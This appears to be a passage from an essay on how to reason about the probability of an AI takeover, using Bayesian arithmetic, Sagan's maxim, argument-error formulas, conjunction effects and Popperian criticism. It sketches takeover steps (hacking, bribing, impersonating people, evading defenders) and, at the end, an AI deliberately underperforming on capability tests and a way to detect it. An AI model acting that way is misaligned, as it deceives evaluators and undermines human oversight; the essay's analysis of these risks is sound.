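The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that every decision about a risk implies a probability, even if no one states it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and a safety measure would remove a hundredth of the risk. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the measure is worth p × $1 trillion. If the measure costs $10 billion, a government that rejects it is acting as though p were below 1 per cent, unless it has some other objection.

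Forecasts can help with such a choice even when they disagree. The measure is worth about $21 billion if the superforecasters' figure of 2.13 per cent for a catastrophe is right, and $120 billion if the AI experts' 12 per cent is right. Both groups should support it if it costs less than $21 billion and oppose it if it costs more than $120 billion. Their disagreement matters only if the cost falls between those amounts. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

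But the calculation only shows what a government would have to believe for its choice to make sense, and gives no reason to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state which limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not one. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. Their objection is stronger against a ban on publishing AI models than against spending money on better security, which would be useful even if the risk of a takeover were tiny.

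The arithmetic also stops being useful if the loss has no limit. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which could be trillions of lives. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then justify almost any expense, whether the superforecasters or the experts were right.

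## Reasoning by conjecture where evidence is missing

Nobody has seen a superintelligence try to take over or seen people keep one under control, so claims about how such a contest would end are conjectures. Without direct evidence, people have to judge these claims by whether they are consistent, what they explain and how well they survive criticism. Sceptics often start with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in 1979.

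### What makes a claim extraordinary

Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that people have therefore misused the maxim to dismiss findings that are merely new or unpopular. He traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume's essay on miracles. For Hume, a claim was extraordinary if an enormous number of observations directly contradicted it. Thorstad, who applies the maxim to rapid self-improvement by AI, uses the word more broadly for any claim with a low prior probability, which is the probability it deserves before anyone considers the evidence for it.

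Bayes' theorem shows how much evidence a claim with a low prior probability needs. It multiplies the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a friend reports every animal that enters the garden, but on one day in a thousand reports one that wasn't there. If foxes visit on one day in ten, a report of a fox raises the odds from 1:9 to about 111:1. If a lion would visit on one day in a million, a report of a lion raises the odds from about 1:1,000,000 to only about 1:1,000. A second, equally reliable witness would bring them to about even, provided that the two witnesses' errors were independent.

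A forecast of an AI takeover is not an extraordinary claim by Hume's definition, because nobody has watched superhuman machines try to gain control and fail. By Thorstad's definition, whether it is extraordinary depends on its prior probability, which people often set by deciding which past pattern will continue. Thorstad's example of how badly this can go is a famous model published in 1960, which extended the accelerating growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026. The actual figure for 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Growth that speeds up for a long time can still level off, so Thorstad wants strong reasons to think that AI's growth would not.

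Sceptics also have to choose a past pattern to reason from, and the obvious one is that people have always controlled their machines. That pattern is poor evidence about machines more capable than the people using them, because none of the machines so far could outwit anyone. Anyone who expects such machines to arrive and people to stay in charge is assuming either that the machines will not seek power or that people can stop them if they do. This may well be true, but it is a claim about machines that nobody has built.

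The probabilities of takeover and of no takeover also add up to 100 per cent, so the two claims can't both be extraordinary in Thorstad's sense. "No takeover" starts with an advantage because it covers many futures, including all those in which nobody builds a superintelligence. It loses much of that advantage if we assume that a superintelligence exists and tries to take control. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts Sagan's maxim but thinks that AI transforming the world within a few decades is "not as extraordinary a claim as one might think". If he is right, an attempted takeover is more likely, but that doesn't show whether it would succeed.

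### Why sounding absurd is not enough

People often set a prior by how absurd a claim sounds, and Yudkowsky warns against this. In one of his examples, American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud in 1913, partly for the "absurd" statement that it would soon be possible to send a human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers did in 1915.

Scott Alexander, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, describes someone who hears about evolution and refuses to think any further because it seems obvious to them that monkeys can't turn into humans. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says this kind of reaction goes wrong when we know a law that overrides appearances, when statistics contradict common sense, or when the familiar features of the world change over the period in question. A helium balloon is an example of the first case, since it rises although nearly everything else falls.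 Yudkowsky thinks the third case is usual over fifty years. Physical laws are steadier, and he notes that none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the conservation of energy.

Yudkowsky goes further and says that people who dismissed absurd-sounding futures would have done better to say they didn't know. This is doubtful, because the famous examples are all predictions that came true. Sounding absurd can justify giving a prediction a low probability, though not a negligible one. Suppose that 1,000 predictions made in 1900 sounded absurd and 50 of them came true. Someone who called each one unlikely would have been right in 950 cases. But someone who gave each a one-in-a-million chance would have been badly wrong, since at those odds even one success would be very surprising.

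Forecasters of a takeover also rely on absurdity when they compare humans guarding a superintelligence to small children guarding an adult. The absurdity of that image does not measure how likely the humans are to fail.

### When the argument might be wrong

An argument can produce a more extreme probability than anyone should believe, because it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula:

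P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A is the statement that the argument is sound. The argument itself can give only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Suppose a sceptic has an argument that takeover is nearly impossible. If it is sound, the chance is one in a million. The sceptic is 95 per cent sure that it is sound and would otherwise put the chance of takeover at 1 per cent:

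0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

The result is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance of a mistake.

Now suppose a forecaster has an argument that takeover is nearly certain. It gives 99 per cent if it is sound. The forecaster is 60 per cent sure of it and would otherwise say 5 per cent:

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.614

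The probability of takeover falls to 61 per cent, and the chance that people stay in control rises from 1 per cent to nearly 39.

Both results move away from the extreme, but the sceptic's is sensitive to the fallback figure, while the forecaster's depends more on confidence in the argument. Raising the sceptic's fallback from 1 per cent to 20 would increase the result twentyfold, to 1 per cent. Cutting the forecaster's fallback from 5 per cent to zero would lower the result only to 59 per cent, whereas halving the forecaster's confidence in the argument would lower it to 33 per cent.

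A sceptic might object that a mistake is as likely to have made the figure too high as too low. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* answers with an election model that gives one candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, its user knows nothing about the election and should return to about 50 per cent. But someone who holds one of a billion lottery tickets need not raise their estimate of their chance of winning in case the draw is rigged, because whoever rigged it is no more likely to favour them than anyone else. A sceptic could claim that one in a million is a starting point of this kind for takeover. But a lottery has a known number of equally likely tickets, and nobody has listed a million equally likely futures of which takeover is only one.

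Even careful arguments fail fairly often. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers. They also examine a 1999 argument that an American particle collider would not turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The argument put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, but it had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

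The argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so the gap had not hidden a danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for such disasters. A calculation can produce a number that small, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is vastly larger.

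Arguments about takeover are much less exact than particle physics, so 95 per cent confidence is generous to the sceptic. Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in an argument's calculations, in its model of the situation and in the theory behind it. titotal's calculation about falling apples was out by a factor of ten, but this did not affect his conclusion. His choice of Stockfish to represent a clever opponent weakened his argument more. Mistakes in theory are the hardest to notice. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, and he could not have allowed for radioactivity because nobody had discovered it.

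Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the problem. If the sceptic had two, each 95 per cent likely to be sound, both would fail only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the probability of takeover would drop to about 1 in 38,000. The forecaster's 61 per cent would rise to 84 per cent with a second argument as good as the first. But arguments are seldom fully independent. A sceptic might argue that an AI would need experiments and also that it would need robots, but a company could remove both obstacles by putting AI in charge of an automated laboratory. Two arguments for takeover might likewise share the assumption that better thinking reliably brings more power.

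The 95 and 60 per cent in these examples are only judgements. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such figures by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. However, the comparison makes forecasts of takeover seem better supported than they are, because the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier shuttle flights.

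Some readers worry that the formula would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous. An AI takeover is different because people have described ways it could happen, though those ways may still be very improbable.

### Losing to moves nobody can foresee

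Yudkowsky argues that people can expect a superintelligence to beat them and take over, even if every plan they imagine for it has a flaw. In his analogy, an amateur who plays a chess master can be confident of losing without being able to predict the master's moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as the master.

The amateur is confident because the players' ratings are based on a record of past games. Without that record, the argument is much weaker. If a stranger who seems very clever plays a game that nobody has played before, the stranger may well win. But an onlooker couldn't say whether the chance was 55 per cent or 99.99, because nobody knows how much cleverness helps in that game or whether the two sides start out equal. Even in chess, titotal usually beat Stockfish when it played without its queen, although he couldn't have predicted its moves.

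No one has a record of superintelligences competing with humanity. The closest substitutes are human conquests and tests of persuasion, forecasting and hacking, and each covers at most part of such a contest. A forecaster can extrapolate from these cases, but any confidence in the result then depends on them, including their weaknesses, and gets no extra support from the analogy to a chess master.

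*Set Sail For Fail?* takes the risk from AI seriously but also doubts that a superintelligence's plans would be so hard to foresee. The essay argues that people in the tenth century could not have imagined an air conditioner because they did not know the physics it relies on, whereas people today roughly know the laws of physics and can foresee the main steps an AI would take. The AI would acquire resources and protect itself, at first by hacking, bribing and impersonating people, and later by giving people orders and perhaps building robots.

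The author is probably right about the broad steps. Knowing them lets people guard banks, laboratories and data centres even if they don't know which an AI would attack first. But knowing the basic laws doesn't prevent surprises. Programmers know exactly what each instruction in a computer does, yet attackers still find ways into their software that the programmers never considered.

Failure to think of a workable method of takeover is stronger evidence against one if people are good at finding such methods. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some method would work, and a team of experts searches without success. If the team had a 50 per cent chance of finding any method that existed, the probability should fall to 11 per cent. If its chance was only 5 per cent, the probability should fall only to 19 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to forecasters who can't think of a safeguard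 that would hold. Sceptics who trust that somebody would find a way to stop the AI are also relying on moves that nobody has foreseen, so they too need a track record to support their view. People have stopped many computer viruses and epidemics, but they have never stopped an opponent cleverer than themselves.

### Detailed stories and long chains

When forecasters do describe a plan that an AI could use to take over, each detail they add can only lower the probability that the whole forecast is right, because it rules out some of the other ways a takeover could happen. Similarly, a burglar is much less likely to break into a particular house on a Tuesday, through the kitchen window, with a crowbar, than to break into it at some point this year.

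Details nevertheless make a story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that they had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one.

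A reader should therefore be careful not to count the vividness of Sable's story as evidence. A hole in the story doesn't rule out a takeover either, because one could happen in another way. Reassuring stories have the same weakness. In one such story, an engineer notices something odd, the company raises the alarm and a government cuts the power. Each step is easy to imagine, but all three have to happen.

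*Set Sail For Fail?* recommends using as few premises as possible. It leaves out nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and tries to show that an AI could be dangerous with only speed, memory and better planning. The essay acknowledges that this covers less of the total risk but argues that it makes a stronger argument. It still assumes that someone has given the AI a harmful goal, so it tests only the AI's power.

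Long chains of steps can mislead in the opposite direction. In a 2023 essay, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and concluded that AI had only a 0.4 per cent chance of transforming the economy by 2043, although the lowest of the ten was 16 per cent. Ten steps at 58 per cent each would give about the same answer, and ten at 80 per cent would give 11 per cent. Dividing a claim into more steps makes it look less likely unless the forecaster gives the smaller steps higher probabilities.

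The steps may also be correlated. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for takeover in five steps. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 3 per cent. Suppose instead that they all depend on how capable AI becomes, and that there is an even chance it becomes very capable. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true if it does, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five are true rises to about 30 per cent.

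Carlsmith's conditional probabilities avoid this mistake in principle, but they are hard to estimate. Someone who doubts the first premise has to imagine being wrong about it, then work out what else they would be wrong about. The calculation also applies to safeguards. Five safeguards that each fail half the time would all fail about 3 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but about 30 per cent of the time if one very capable AI could defeat most of them.

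Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route also leaves out the other routes. Ten independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give a 26 per cent chance that at least one worked. But forecasters who list many routes can overestimate the risk, since the routes may not be independent. If all ten required the AI to obtain robots without anyone objecting, and that was the hard part, the total might be little more than 3 per cent.

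### Bayes and Popper

All these calculations treat a conjecture as something with a probability. The philosopher Karl Popper thought science did not work this way. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he argued that one observation can refute a general theory but no number of observations can prove it. Scientists should therefore propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have found a different result at the eclipse of 1919. He thought less of Freud's theories because they seemed able to explain anything a patient did.

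The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, adds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a story about another god would have worked just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but anyone who accepts that explanation must also accept that Australia has summer at the same time.

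By this standard, both sides have bad habits. A forecaster who answers every obstacle by supposing that the AI is clever enough to get round it gives an explanation that is very easy to vary. So does a sceptic who decides, after each new AI achievement, that the task never required much intelligence. Bayesians object too, because a result gives little support to a claim that would have fitted any other.

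The two approaches differ more over what to do before any test is possible. Deutsch rejects assigning probabilities to theories. He is especially critical of forecasts that depend on knowledge nobody has yet created, which he calls prophecy. On his view, neither 61 per cent nor 1 in 2,000 would mean anything. His approach avoids false precision, but a government acting on the best surviving explanation would still not know how much to spend in case that explanation is wrong.

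Popper's method also requires that someone survive the test that refutes a conjecture. Engineers can test whether a bridge will hold by clearing everyone off it and loading it with lorries. Nobody can safely test whether humanity would keep control of a hostile superintelligence, so people have to test smaller claims that the answer depends on.

Bayesians have trouble allowing for ideas that nobody has had. A detective who divides 100 per cent of the probability among three suspects can never conclude that someone else did it. Knab (2018), in *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology*, argues that a Bayesian can look for unknown explanations without being inconsistent. The detective might set aside 20 per cent for an unknown culprit and raise that figure as the case against each suspect weakens. Forecasters still have to use judgement to decide how much probability to set aside for unknown methods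 of attack or defence.

Deutsch also conjectures that people can understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and memory. If so, an AI could think much faster than people, but they could eventually understand any of its thoughts. This would undermine takeover scenarios that require a better kind of thinking than people's, but not Karnofsky's, which requires only a large number of AIs. The conjecture would be harder to believe if AIs kept producing working inventions that no team of people could understand, even with years of study and the best tools.

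### What each side could say in advance

Ord and colleagues suggest testing a theory of great disasters by asking what it predicts about smaller, more common ones. Forecasters and sceptics could similarly commit themselves to predictions about what AI will do well before it could take over:

| Subject | Would count against the forecasters | Would count against the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Laboratories run by AI still need about as many experiments as those run by people | They need a tenth as many, including for new kinds of device |
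| Prediction | AI's lead over the best human forecasters stays small | The lead grows each year, including on rare events and on what an action would cause |
| Persuasion | In security exercises, trained staff refuse an AI as often as a skilled human | The AI gets staff to break important rules many times as often |
| Staying hidden | As models improve, active defenders still find and remove them within days | An AI pays for its own computers and stays undetected for months |
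| Physical work | Long after AI outperforms engineers at design, factories still need people for repairs | Robots run and repair a chip factory for a year without staff |

Both sides would have to set the numbers and dates before seeing the results, because "small" and "many times" are easy to reinterpret afterwards. Most of these observations are about an AI's power, and an AI that passed every test might still not want to take over.

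No single result would settle the dispute. If a result were four times as likely if the forecasters are right as if the sceptics are, it would raise a 1 per cent estimate to about 4 per cent and a 60 per cent estimate to about 86 per cent. An equally strong result for the sceptics would lower the 60 per cent estimate to about 27 per cent. Several results favouring the same side would move the estimates further, but they would count for less if a single improvement in AI had caused them all.

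A failed takeover attempt would be especially easy to misread. Suppose an AI seized a few hundred computers and people removed it within a week. Forecasters could say that AIs try to take control, and sceptics could say that people can stop them. Both would be right about that AI, but they could not conclude much about a more capable one unless they had predicted beforehand how the chance of success would rise with ability.

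An AI that wanted power would also have a reason to do badly on some of these tests. A poor result is therefore weaker evidence for the sceptics than a good result is for the forecasters, unless the testers can check that the AI was trying. One way to check is to train a copy of the AI on the same task. If the copy improves much faster than the training should allow, the original may have been hiding its ability.
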